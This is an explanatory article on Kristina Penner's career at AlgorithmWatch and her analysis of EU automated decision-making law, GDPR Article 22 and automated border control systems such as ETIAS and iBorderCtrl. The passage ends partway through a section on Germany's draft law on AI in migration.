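# Kristina Penner: career and work at AlgorithmWatch

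## Who is Kristina Penner, and what has her career been?

Kristina Penner is a researcher and manager who has worked at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that does research and advocacy on how automated decisions affect people and society. She was its executive advisor in 2019 and later became its operations manager. Outside the organisation, she is probably best known for writing the European Union chapter of *Automating Society* (2019), AlgorithmWatch's survey of automated decision-making in Europe. The chapter includes an analysis of automated border control. Her earlier work concerned asylum law, journalism and peace processes in the Philippines.

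Little else about her career is public. Nearly all the available detail comes from three short biographical notes: one in the 2019 report, one from a conference that year and one in a later staff announcement. None of them names an employer before AlgorithmWatch or gives a date for anything she did. All three are in the third person, so the phrasing may not be hers.

### AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch is a gGmbH, a limited company with charitable status under German law. Its *Transparency & Governance reporting* gives 2017 as the year it was established. In a press release about a new shareholder, AlgorithmWatch named Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp as co-founders. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Algorithm Watch (AlgorithmWatch)*, also lists Lorena Jaume-Palasí and Katharina Anna Zweig. The press release mentions Matzat and Spielkamp because the new shareholder was joining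 them, and it does not rule out other founders.

Spielkamp, a journalist, is still executive director. AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* lists two other owners: Christina Elmer, a professor of digital and data journalism in Dortmund, and Angela Müller, who runs the Swiss sister organisation. According to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026), Spielkamp holds half the shares and the other two a quarter each.

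In 2019 AlgorithmWatch described its task as evaluating and explaining algorithmic processes that predict or prescribe what people do, or that make decisions automatically. In practice, its work combines journalism, technical research and lobbying for regulation. For example, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2026), during three German state elections in 2024 it put 817 prompts on 14 topics to language models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and collected 598,717 responses. Many of the inaccuracies it had found a year earlier were still there. In late August Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which had answered nearly all the questions about candidates, began to block more than 80 percent of them. AlgorithmWatch credits its own pressure for the change. That is plausible, since it and Microsoft had been sharing data, but it is AlgorithmWatch's own interpretation of Microsoft's motives.

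Grants made up about €1.93 million of AlgorithmWatch's €2.01 million income in 2025, and donations about €35,000. The 2019 report describes an organisation funded by private foundations and individual donors, but it now receives government money too. Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the organisation's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, shows that a federal ministry was its largest single funder in 2025. The ministry gave between €420,000 and €430,000, roughly a fifth of that year's income. The Alfred Landecker Foundation, the Schöpflin Stiftung and the Stiftung Mercator each gave between €230,000 and €280,000.

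### Automated decision-making

Penner and AlgorithmWatch both use "automated decision-making" (ADM) as their central term. It means handing all or part of a decision about people to a data-driven system, and it also covers the choice to use that system and the setting in which it runs.

The second half of that definition matters most. Brigitte Alfter, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp, who signed the introduction to the 2019 report, say an ADM system includes a model for reaching decisions, an algorithm that turns the model into code, the data that the code uses, and the whole political and economic environment around it. Their example is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. One can ask whether SyRI's data are lawful and whether its model is biased, but they also want to know why the government wanted it. Budget cuts may have left too few case workers, or ministers may have wanted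 to push poor people into low-paid jobs, and a purely technical audit would miss both possibilities.

They had several reasons for preferring this term to "artificial intelligence", which already dominated the debate in 2019. They thought "artificial intelligence" was too vague to be useful because it covers a wide range of disputed ideas. They also objected to the word "intelligence" because it suggests that a machine has intentions and a will of its own. The most practical reason was that a debate about AI would overlook simple systems. For example, a points table that sorts benefit claimants by risk can seriously harm a claimant, even though it involves nothing that most people would call AI.

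The definition's breadth made it harder to apply. Alfter, Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp admit that much of the discussion among contributors was about whether a given example fitted, and that most borderline cases were included. The wording is also inconsistent from one sentence to the next about whether the decision itself or only its execution is delegated to someone who uses an automated model. Still, the breadth matters for Penner's subject because the definition explicitly includes systems that merely support a decision. Software that gives a border guard a risk score therefore counts as ADM even if the guard makes the final decision.

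### Education and work before AlgorithmWatch

Penner has a master's degree in International Studies / Peace and Conflict Research from Goethe University in Frankfurt, according to all three biographical notes. The year of the degree and the subject of any thesis are not public.

The fullest account of what she did besides studying is the note in the 2019 report. It lists two strands of work, one of which is research and counselling on how authorities apply European and German asylum law. The note has no details of the counselling, but such work usually means helping asylum seekers understand the procedure, prepare for interviews and respond to decisions. If hers did, it would have given her a view of border and migration policy from the applicant's side.

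The other strand is media and peace work. She took part in projects on the use of media in civil society and on conflict-sensitive journalism, in which reporters consider how their coverage may inflame or calm a dispute. She also worked on involving stakeholders, the groups a settlement affects, in peace processes in the Philippines. re:publica's *Kristina Penner*, a biography for the 2019 re:publica conference, also mentions "community journalism" and the inclusion of communities as well as stakeholders. Neither text makes clear whether the journalism projects also took place in the Philippines, whether she lived there, which of the country's peace processes she worked on, or for whom.

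The asylum work appears only in the 2019 report, not in the conference biography or the later staff announcement. This is probably because AlgorithmWatch wanted to show why she was qualified to write about borders, noting that her analysis "builds on her previous experience" in the field, while the other two notes had no such purpose. This part of her biography is the most relevant to her best-known subject, but the only source for it is a single sentence from her employer.

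Neither Penner nor AlgorithmWatch appears to have publicly explained why she moved from this work to the study of algorithms. The sentence about asylum law explains only her choice of topic once she was there. The date of the move is also uncertain. AlgorithmWatch finished editing the report on 30 November 2018 and published it in January 2019 with Penner listed as executive advisor, so she had probably joined by late 2018.

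### Executive advisor

Penner's title, executive advisor, suggests that she worked closely with the executive director, but AlgorithmWatch never published a description of the job. While in the post, she wrote the European Union chapter of the report and helped edit the rest. The job also seems to have had a public side, judging by her biography at re:publica, a large annual conference on digital society in Berlin.

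AlgorithmWatch listed Penner's research interests as automated decision-making (ADM) in social welfare systems, social scoring, the effects of ADM on society, and "participatory and empowering concepts".

In the report's chapter on the United Kingdom, data journalist Tom Wills gives a good example of the first. He describes how English town halls use automated systems to help set "personal budgets", the sums people receive for care because of illness, disability or age. Around 500,000 people had such budgets in 2014–15, though nobody knows how many of the sums came from an automated system. Wills cites legal research which found that the automated figures did not always match people's needs, and that councils could use the systems to carry out spending cuts. Few of the people affected would have known that an algorithm was involved. Rosamunde van Brakel's chapter on Belgium describes another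 case, in which the Flemish employment service analysed how job seekers clicked through its website. It considered calling in those who seemed too inactive, with a penalty as the next step.

In social scoring, a related idea, an authority or company gathers data on how people behave, combines them into a rating, and treats people according to it. The last interest on the list is the least clear, and AlgorithmWatch did not elaborate on it. It presumably refers to ways of giving the people whom a system judges some say in how it works or whether it exists. AlgorithmWatch also did not attach any publications to the list, so the list is better evidence of what Penner wanted to work on than of what she had finished.

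### Operations manager

Her next known post was operations manager at AlgorithmWatch, which welcomed her back in this new role in a staff announcement, *More Algorithms, more Watchers*. She was responsible for developing the organisation, its teams and its personnel, and for its internal processes and structures. The announcement lists no research duties and mentions her share in the 2019 report as previous work.

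The announcement is undated, but it cannot be older than April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It says that one new colleague was studying algorithmic systems at work in the context of the "proposed EU AI Act". It also says that Tobias Urech was joining as a campaigner and fundraiser in Switzerland. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023), the Swiss organisation's annual report, describes him as an existing team member who stays on, so 2022 is the latest plausible year.

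The Swiss report helps narrow down the date of the announcement. The team there grew from three people to five during 2022. Its director, Anna Mätzener, left that autumn, and Angela Müller, who had been there since early 2021, took over. Bettina Dürr and Estelle Pannatier were new, and Fabienne Leuenberger took charge of operations. These numbers add up if Leuenberger was also new and Urech was the third member at the start of the year. In that case, he had arrived by the end of 2021, and the announcement was most likely made between late April and December 2021, assuming that AlgorithmWatch introduced recruits reasonably soon after hiring them.

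This timing also helps to explain why AlgorithmWatch wanted an operations manager. *The AlgorihmWatch team continues to grow* (2021), which introduced a separate group of recruits from the start of that year, reported that the organisation's staff had more than doubled in twelve months. A group that grows so fast soon needs someone to organise hiring, responsibilities and routines. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch had an average of 27 employees, up from 21.5 the year before, and spent about €1.37 million on staff, roughly two thirds of its income.

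### Her present role

No public document under the name Penner shows what she did after that, but a profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts, gives a strong hint. The profile, *Kristina Hübner*, describes a deputy director of AlgorithmWatch whose earlier roles there included executive advisor and operations manager. It also lists degrees from two universities, including Goethe University Frankfurt, and asylum counselling at Amnesty International Germany.

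Kristina Hübner and Kristina Penner are probably the same person. AlgorithmWatch is small, and it is unlikely that two women called Kristina both studied in Frankfurt, counselled asylum seekers and then held the same two posts. The profile lists Hübner at the organisation from March 2018, which is consistent with Penner being there by the end of that year.

The match between Hübner and Penner remains an inference, because the profile never mentions the name Penner and neither AlgorithmWatch nor Penner appears to have confirmed it publicly. The journalism projects and the work in the Philippines, which feature in all three of Penner's biographies, are missing from Hübner's profile. The profile also lists several posts that no biography of Penner mentions, and those belong to her career only if the inference is right. The Org is a third party, and its pages are not fully consistent. The text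 of the profile describes Hübner as head of operations, but The Org's *AlgorithmWatch*, the chart for the whole organisation, lists Kathleen Georgi in that job and Hübner as deputy director.

Official records confirm Hübner's seniority but do not help with the match. Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), the lobby register entry from July 2023, lists her beside Spielkamp as a "Prokuristin", someone with broad statutory power to sign for a company under German commercial law. The July 2026 entry lists Spielkamp as the only authorised representative. Hübner may have given up the signing power or left, or AlgorithmWatch may just have filled in the form differently. AlgorithmWatch's annual report for 2024 does not settle the matter either, as it introduces the heads of journalism, tech research, policy and communications but mentions neither Penner nor Hübner.

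## What did she contribute to the Automating Society reports?

Penner contributed the European Union chapter to the 2019 report and co-wrote the EU chapter of the second edition in 2020. She mainly argued that Article 22, the EU's best-known rule on automated decisions, would rarely apply, and she suggested other laws that might do more. Court rulings have since made Article 22 stronger than she expected, but it still does little about harm to groups.

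### How AlgorithmWatch made the 2019 report

AlgorithmWatch produced the report with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and with a grant from the Open Society Foundations. It covers 12 EU countries and the EU itself. Public debate about ADM had relied mostly on American examples, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and AlgorithmWatch wanted to show that similar systems were already in use in Europe.

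The contributors worked from four questions: how does society discuss automated decision-making, what rules have people proposed, who oversees it, and which systems are already in use? They had about five days each, which left no time to investigate, file freedom of information requests, or press companies and authorities that refused to answer. Much of the report therefore depends on what governments and companies had already made public. AlgorithmWatch also left out systems from American companies, although it acknowledged that they dominated many European markets.

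AlgorithmWatch fairly called the report an exploratory study. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's launch statement, *When Machines Decide*, it contains more than 60 examples. These are good evidence that automated decision-making was widespread in Europe, but not evidence of how well the systems worked.

Matthias Spielkamp was the project's editor and Brigitte Alfter coordinated the research network, while Penner and the data journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril did "additional editing". Penner's re:publica biography accurately describes her as a co-author. Her chapter is the longest, at 22 pages including its title page, and the next longest, on Germany, has 12.

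### What her chapter covers

Much of the chapter lists who was doing what about AI in Brussels in 2018. Penner covers the Commission's strategy, the Parliament's work on robots, the expert groups and the main lobby groups, and looks at whether and how each addressed ADM. She argues that ADM systems are central to many debates that are nominally about AI.

She seldom comments on what she describes, but she praised the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other interest groups, for its precise analysis of AI. The committee wanted guidance on which decisions should never be left to machines. She was more sceptical of the Commission, and warned that its new expert bodies and consultations might have too little influence on how it carried out its strategy. She also noted that the Parliament's public consultation on robotics included no questions about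 automated decisions, though some respondents brought up algorithmic discrimination.

### Why she expected Article 22 to apply rarely

Article 22 is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. Penner identified three conditions that a case must meet before the right applies at all:

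- The decision is fully automated.
- It uses personal data.
- It has legal effects on the person, or similarly significant ones.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to score benefit claims for fraud risk. The software uses personal data, including claimants' income and family records, and an official stops the payments of nearly everyone with a high score. The effect is significant, since guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Penner cites, give the denial of social benefits as an example. But the official made the final decision, so on a literal reading it was not fully automated and Article 22 does not protect the claimant, even if the official hardly looked at the file.

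Penner thought the law failed to reflect how varied ADM systems already were, including those whose recommendations people follow without question. She concluded that the GDPR's rules on ADM would probably apply only "in the rarest of cases". She was largely summarizing other people's legal research, and she acknowledged that experts still disagreed about what counts as a "decision".

However, she left out an important part of the guidelines. The authorities also wrote that a decision still counts as fully automated if an official routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. The decision in the example could therefore fall under Article 22. In practice this might not help the claimant much, because guidelines do not bind courts and it is hard to prove that an official never really considered a file. Penner's conclusion was a reasonable prediction about practice,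 but it made the law look weaker than it was.

Her other objection was that the GDPR would miss harm to groups. Its rules on transparency and impact assessments protect the rights of individuals but do not give outsiders the access they would need to check whether a system is fair to a whole section of society. *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (2019), probably the English version of a German study that she cites repeatedly, also distinguishes individual rights, such as control over one's own data, from the interests of groups and society, which it lists as fairness, non-discrimination, social inclusion and pluralism.

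The report's joint recommendations use predictive policing as an example. In her chapter on Belgium, Rosamunde van Brakel describes a police force on the coast that uses software to predict which neighbourhoods are likely to have burglaries, and sends officers there. A system like this can work without personal data, and then the GDPR does not apply. Discrimination law may not help either, because the software has not singled out any individual resident, even if the whole area gets far more police attention than others.

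### Which other laws she suggested

One alternative was EU employment equality law, which bans discrimination at work on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Penner thought it might cover people who work through online platforms as well as formal employees. If an app gave women worse shifts than men, the women could challenge this without first showing that no human was involved in the decision. They would still need evidence of the pattern, which the company would usually hold.

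Penner may have expected too much of this law. She wrote that the EU Court of Justice's 2018 Egenberger ruling had extended protection to every ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including property and social origin. But the case was about a job applicant's religion, and the Court did not extend protection to all of those grounds.

Her other main example was the EU's rules on algorithmic trading in financial markets, which have applied since January 2018. High-frequency trading firms must keep records of their trading systems and algorithms for at least five years. The EU's markets regulator wanted those records to include who is in charge of each algorithm, what kind of decision it makes and what controls are in place. This approach does not depend on a victim noticing the harm and complaining, so it suits harm to groups better than Article 22 does. Penner suggested it as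 a model but did not work out how it would apply to, say, a welfare office. She also mentioned consumer, competition and media law, without much detail.

### What she added in 2020

Penner and Fabio Chiusi wrote the EU chapter of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, which covers 16 countries. Penner is named first. Chiusi also managed the project and was one of the report's four editors, but Penner was not an editor this time. The chapter does not show who wrote which part, so its opinions belong to both of them.

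They returned to Article 22 and argued that the first GDPR cases had shown its limits. In one, a Swedish school had tested face recognition on a single class, relying on consent, but the data protection authority found the consent invalid because of the imbalance of power between school and pupils. In another, the French authority objected to plans for face recognition at two high schools. Neither case depended on Article 22, so they are weak evidence of what it can do. But they show that regulators could use other parts of the GDPR against such systems, which is more encouraging than Penner's first chapter.

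The 2020 chapter is also more critical of EU institutions. In 2019 Penner had described the Commission's expert group on AI without much comment, but she and Chiusi now pointed out that 24 of its 52 members came from business and only five from civil society organisations. They reported complaints from two members that industry representatives had removed "red lines" against uses such as citizen scoring from the group's ethics guidelines. They also criticised the Commission for dropping a proposed three-to-five-year moratorium on live face recognition in public places.

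### How her legal argument has held up

The most important test came in December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

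This is close to the problem Penner described. Article 22 can now apply even when a human makes the final decision. The claimant in the welfare example would have a better chance today, particularly if a separate agency had calculated the score. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when an official gives a score some weight but also considers other evidence, as happens with many decision-support systems.

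The Court went further in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. In 2019 Penner had reported serious doubts about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

The wording of Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. This would make automation easier to justify, because a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The change would not directly reverse the SCHUFA ruling, which was about what counts as a decision. The proposal needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

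The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the financial rules Penner had suggested as a model. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including many for hiring, credit and welfare, must document how the systems work, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, many public bodies must also assess which groups it could harm. A person can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a significant decision even if a human made the final choice, which avoids the main weakness Penner saw in Article 22.

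However, the Act does not cover everything that Penner would call ADM. A simple points table written by officials is probably not an "AI system" under the Act's definition. The ban on some predictive policing covers predictions about individuals, so it mostly does not apply to software that ranks neighbourhoods. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. Penner was too pessimistic about Article 22 but right that it would not be enough.

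### The recommendations on superintelligence

The introductory part of the 2019 report ends with joint recommendations, which have no named author. They include better training for officials, more money for civil society groups and stronger oversight bodies. Another is to confine the debate about AI to "current or imminent developments". The report describes discussion of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as "mere speculation" and a distraction. In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's statement, Spielkamp likewise called such ideas "practically irrelevant".

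Penner's chapter mentions superintelligence only once, as the last of eleven policy areas listed by the Economic and Social Committee, and gives no sign of her own opinion.

Leading AI companies now discuss superintelligence as something to prepare for. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. The report's claim that superintelligence was a distraction is therefore much less convincing now, although it described the situation "right now" and did not rule out a later change.

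### Launch, talks and the Atlas of Automation

AlgorithmWatch launched the report at the European Parliament in Brussels on 29 January 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* (2019), the hosts were Liisa Jaakonsaari, Julia Reda and Michał Boni, from three different political groups. AlgorithmWatch also presented the report at two privacy conferences, Privacy Camp and CPDP. The announcement does not name the presenters at any of these events, so it is unclear whether Penner spoke.

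AlgorithmWatch's *#rp19 talk* (2019) confirms that she and Spielkamp presented the findings at the re:publica conference on 7 May, in a session called "Citizen Scoring in the EU – it happens at home, not only in China!". They argued that governments used such systems more widely than most people knew, and with too little oversight. Their examples included the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI and a Danish plan to find children at risk by combining their parents' health, tax and criminal records with reports from kindergartens and schools.

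They also discussed the Swedish town of Trelleborg, where software checked benefit applications against tax data and automatically issued decisions. This system is less obviously "scoring" than the other two, but it is much closer to what Article 22 was meant to cover. A court in The Hague halted the Dutch system in February 2020. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which supports Penner's point that data protection law should not be the only defence against ADM.

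Penner was not listed as a speaker at every event about the report. Dataharvest's *Let’s see the evidence! Where algorithmic decisions are used in real life* (2019), the programme entry for a journalism conference session on 18 May, lists only Spielkamp, Kayser-Bril and Alfter.

Her other known publication from this period is AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas of Automation*, a survey of ADM in Germany published in April 2019. Lorenz Matzat edited it, and she is one of seven listed contributors. The imprint does not show what each contributor did, so the EU chapter of the 2019 *Automating Society* report is the only substantial text that is clearly hers alone.

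## What did she write about automated border control, and how has it held up?

Penner's analysis of border control takes up about the last four pages of her European Union chapter in AlgorithmWatch's 2019 report, and draws on her asylum work and her research on automated decision-making. She described the EU's plans to link its border databases and to screen travellers before they leave home, as well as a research project that tested an automated lie detector. The EU's plans have run years behind the official timetable she reported, and no EU country is known to have adopted the lie detector. But her concern about software that sorts travellers by risk is still relevant, because EU law now regulates such software without banning it.

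### Linking the databases

When she was writing, the EU already had three large databases for this field. VIS holds visa applications, Eurodac holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and SIS II holds alerts, for example about people whom the police want or whom a country has banned. Three more were planned or under construction:

- ECRIS-TCN, an index of non-EU nationals with criminal convictions in the EU.
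- The Entry/Exit System (EES), which records non-EU travellers' border crossings with biometric data.
- ETIAS, which screens visa-exempt travellers, such as Americans, before they travel.

Interoperability means linking these databases so that officials can search them together. Penner described it as part of a move from a "country-centric" to a "person-centric" approach, in which officials would rely less on a traveller's nationality and more on what the databases hold about that person. She was right that the linked system was "on its way" despite strong criticism. The EU adopted the necessary laws in May 2019, four months after the report came out.

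The EES and ETIAS involve humans at different points. With the EES, a border guard still decides whether to let someone in. With ETIAS, software checks each application against EU databases and a watchlist, and approves it if it finds nothing. If there is a match, or if the applicant answers yes to one of the background questions, an official has up to four weeks to assess the case. Refused applicants can appeal.

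This division of labour is fairly sensible, since software can approve people on its own but cannot refuse them. However, officials see only applications the software has already marked as suspicious, which may affect how they assess them.

Penner mentioned that ETIAS includes an "individual risk assessment" but did not explain how it works. The 2018 law that created ETIAS provides for screening rules, which compare applicants with risk profiles based on age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The law forbids officials to refuse someone automatically because they match a profile, and it forbids profiles based on race or religion, but nationality and home city can roughly indicate both. Her omission is significant because the screening rules are the part of ETIAS most likely to cause the discrimination she was worried about.

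### The warnings she cited

Penner made most of her criticism by citing others. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called interoperability "first and foremost a political choice" and saw a trend towards mixing separate areas of law and policy. For example, police may later be able to search the fingerprints someone gave to claim asylum. Marie-Christine Vergiat, a member of the European Parliament, argued that a "presumption of irregularity" was replacing the presumption of innocence.

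The warning about discriminatory profiling came from Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. He argued that linked databases make such profiling more likely because they let officials see several kinds of sensitive data at once, including data that reveal ethnicity, health or religion. He did not object to all profiling.

He also asked what happens when an official can see that a database has an entry on someone but not what the entry says. A guard who sees that a traveller appears in the criminal records index might treat them as dangerous, even if the conviction was for a minor offence many years ago.

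Most of the systems O'Flaherty and Penner warned about did not exist yet, so neither could show that the harm had happened. Raising the warnings in 2018 was still reasonable, because a database is much easier to change before several countries depend on it.

### What happened to EES and ETIAS

Penner reported that the EES would be operational by 2020 and ETIAS in 2021. These were the EU's targets, and it missed both by about five years or more.

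The EES began on 12 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *‘Entry/Exit system’ becomes fully operational in Schengen area*. The European Commission announced in *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) that it was fully operational from 10 April 2026 at all the EU's external border crossings, except those of Cyprus and Ireland.

In practice, its use is still uneven. Countries could apply the rules flexibly during a 150-day grace period that ended on 6 September (Corry 2026, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*). Officials in Brussels had insisted there would be no extension, but they then reportedly let nine countries informally delay the full checks indefinitely (Liang 2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*). The travel industry was still calling the waiting times "unacceptable" in early December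 (Cudahy 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*).

The early figures are weak evidence of whether the system works. EUbusiness reported in April that the EES had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, or about one refusal for every 1,900 crossings. Almost 700 of the people refused were identified as security threats. But border guards also turned people away when they stamped passports by hand, and the figures do not show how many of the people refused under the EES would have been missed under the old system. Wahl (2026) describes a case from Romania that is better evidence in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*. Someone who had been refused entry several times was trying to travel under two identities, and Wahl thinks the old checks would probably not have caught this.

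The Commission's announcement also supports the Data Protection Supervisor's point about mixed purposes. In it, the Commission presents the EES as a way to shorten queues, prevent irregular migration and give law enforcement useful information, all with the same database.

The EES also automatically calculates how many days a visitor may still stay, a simple task that still counts as ADM. If a border post fails to record a departure, a visitor who left on time will appear to have overstayed. Under EU border law, officials may presume that a person without a proper exit record has overstayed, unless the person can produce evidence such as travel tickets. This is close to the "presumption of irregularity" that Vergiat had criticised.

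ETIAS has been delayed even longer. Its official website used to give the last quarter of 2026 as the start date, but the EU removed this and now promises to announce a date several months in advance, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* that there was still no date in mid-October, so ETIAS is almost certainly not running in December 2026. In *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, Corry (2026) attributes the delay to the EES, on which ETIAS depends. O'Flaherty's warning about profiling remains largely untested because the system with the most explicit risk profiles has not started.

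### How iBorderCtrl was meant to work

iBorderCtrl was a research project, funded by the EU, that tested automated lie detection on travellers. The pilots took place in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Penner described a process with roughly six steps:

1. Before the trip, the traveller registers online and uploads pictures of a passport, visa and proof of funds.
2. A computer-animated border guard interviews the traveller through a webcam. The interview is adapted to the traveller's gender, ethnicity and language.
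3. Software analyses tiny facial movements, which the project called "micro-gestures", and estimates the probability that the traveller is lying.
4. At the border, officials use software to compare the traveller's face with the passport and with photos from earlier crossings. Other tools can check fingerprints, the veins in the palm, the authenticity of documents, police databases and social media.
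5. The system combines the results into a single risk score.
6. A human border guard looks at the result and decides what to do.

Penner's account is not quite consistent about who goes through the whole process. She first wrote that travellers who pass the interview can cross without further investigation, but her description of the second stage seems to include a face check and a new risk score for everyone. The difference matters because software alone would effectively clear most travellers under the first version.

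The project also planned a programme to reward frequent travellers based on how many times they had crossed without trouble. Penner did not call this social scoring, though it resembles the systems that interested her elsewhere.

### How good was the lie detector?

Penner reported on a test of the animated guard with 32 people. Twenty-two were men, and only 10 people had an Asian or Arab background; most of the rest were white Europeans. Each person answered 13 questions, and the system judged individual answers correctly 75% of the time on average.

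She criticised the test mainly because the group was unrepresentative and there was a risk of racial bias. This is a serious problem for a system meant for non-EU nationals, many of whom are not white. The group also had only 32 people, so the true accuracy could easily be 10 or 15 percentage points higher or lower, and ten people are far too few to show whether the system works equally well for Asian and Arab travellers.

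Penner did not discuss another problem, which is that most travellers are honest. Suppose a single check is 75% accurate for both liars and truth-tellers, and that 100 of 10,000 travellers lie.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liars | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Honest travellers | 2,475 | 7,425 | 9,900 |
| All travellers | 2,550 | 7,450 | 10,000 |

The check would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest people, so only about 3% of the people it flagged would be lying.

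This calculation does not estimate iBorderCtrl's overall error rate, because the number of liars is invented and the test result Penner gave does not show whether the system was equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers. The 75% figure also applies to a single answer, whereas the system asked 13 questions and combined the interview with other checks. If its errors on each question were independent, a simple majority of the 13 answers would be right about 98% of the time, but the system would still flag about 240 honest travellers along with 98 liars. The errors are probably not independent, because a traveller who looks suspicious during one answer may well look suspicious throughout.

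Penner included the developers' response to the criticism. They said that nobody should expect perfect accuracy from AI-based lie detection. They also said that no component would decide alone, because each would have a weight in the final score, and that a human would remain involved. They therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that the whole system would amount to pseudoscientific border control.

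This reply is only partly convincing. A weak signal can add to better ones only if it contains some real information, and many psychologists doubt that facial movements reliably reveal lies. If they are right, the interview would add noise to the score and should be given almost no weight. A human guard may not fix this, since the guard can inspect a suspicious passport but has no good way to check a computer's reading of someone's face.

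### What became of the project

iBorderCtrl ended in 2019. Its own website had acknowledged that real border checks could not rely on travellers' consent, as the pilots did, and that no EU law allowed the lie detector to be used without it. In July 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border and answered honestly, but it rated four of her 16 answers as false. One person's experience is weak evidence, though it fits the error rate that Penner reported.

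Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, asked the EU's research agency for documents on the project, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency refused access to much of the material, partly to protect the commercial interests of the organisations involved, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that he was entitled to general assessments of such technology, but that the agency could withhold much of what concerned iBorderCtrl specifically. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023.

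The case makes one passage of Penner's chapter look perceptive. She reported the scientists' assurance that economic interests played no role, thanks to EU funding. She then quoted the Commission's "success story" about the project, according to which the partners were likely to benefit from a European security market worth €128 billion. The agency's argument in court confirmed that commercial interests were involved, but not that they influenced the research.

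### What the AI Act says about borders

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions, but only at work and in education. Border authorities can still use lie detectors, which the Act classes as "high-risk", if another law permits them. The Act itself does not give that permission, so the legal gap that iBorderCtrl acknowledged remains.

The Act gives the same treatment to software that assesses whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk. It also covers AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Its ban on predicting crime from a person's profile is unlikely to help most travellers, because predicting that someone will overstay does not usually mean predicting a crime.

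The Act also makes exceptions for migration. Authorities register their high-risk migration systems in a non-public part of the EU database. As passed in 2024, the Act also gives AI components of the large border databases, including the EES and ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before August 2027. The Act addresses some of Penner's concerns about oversight, but outsiders will still find it hard to check these systems for bias.

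### AlgorithmWatch's current work on migration

AlgorithmWatch now goes further than Penner did in 2019. Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch's *Advocacy-Briefing zur Verteidigung der Rechte von Geflüchteten, Asylsuchenden und Migrant*innen*, published in February 2026, calls for complete bans on AI lie detectors and automated risk scoring in migration, asylum and border control. It also calls for a ban on the mass sharing of personal data between migration, welfare, police and security authorities, which would rule out much of the purpose of interoperability. Amnesty wrote the briefing with support from AlgorithmWatch and three other groups, and AlgorithmWatch translated it into German.

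The case for banning lie detectors is strong because there is little evidence that they work. Banning all risk scoring is more debatable. According to the briefing, such scoring is inherently discriminatory because it judges people by factors outside their control. But visa rules already treat people differently by nationality, and human officials have prejudices too. A ban would therefore not end discrimination at the border, though it would stop authorities from automatically applying the same bias to millions of people.

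Nora Oppermann, a junior policy manager, is the person at AlgorithmWatch who focuses on automated border control. According to their staff profile, *Nora Oppermann*, they work mainly on AI and migration, including how automated border surveillance and biometric identification affect people. There is no public sign that Penner is involved in the current work.

### Germany's draft law on AI in migration

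The German cabinet approved a draft law on 29 July 2026 that would allow more AI in visa, residence and asylum procedures. Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026) describe three main uses in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*. Authorities could analyse completed cases to find patterns in how officials decide. They could automatically compare an applicant's statements with the internet, including social media, if there was "legitimate concern" that the evidence was contradictory or implausible. They could also use personal data to train and test their own AI systems.

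The government argues that offices have too few staff for the growing number of applications, and that they interpret the law inconsistently. It says AI would make procedures faster and better, which would also help skilled workers who want to come to Germany. Caseworkers would remain responsible for individual decisions.

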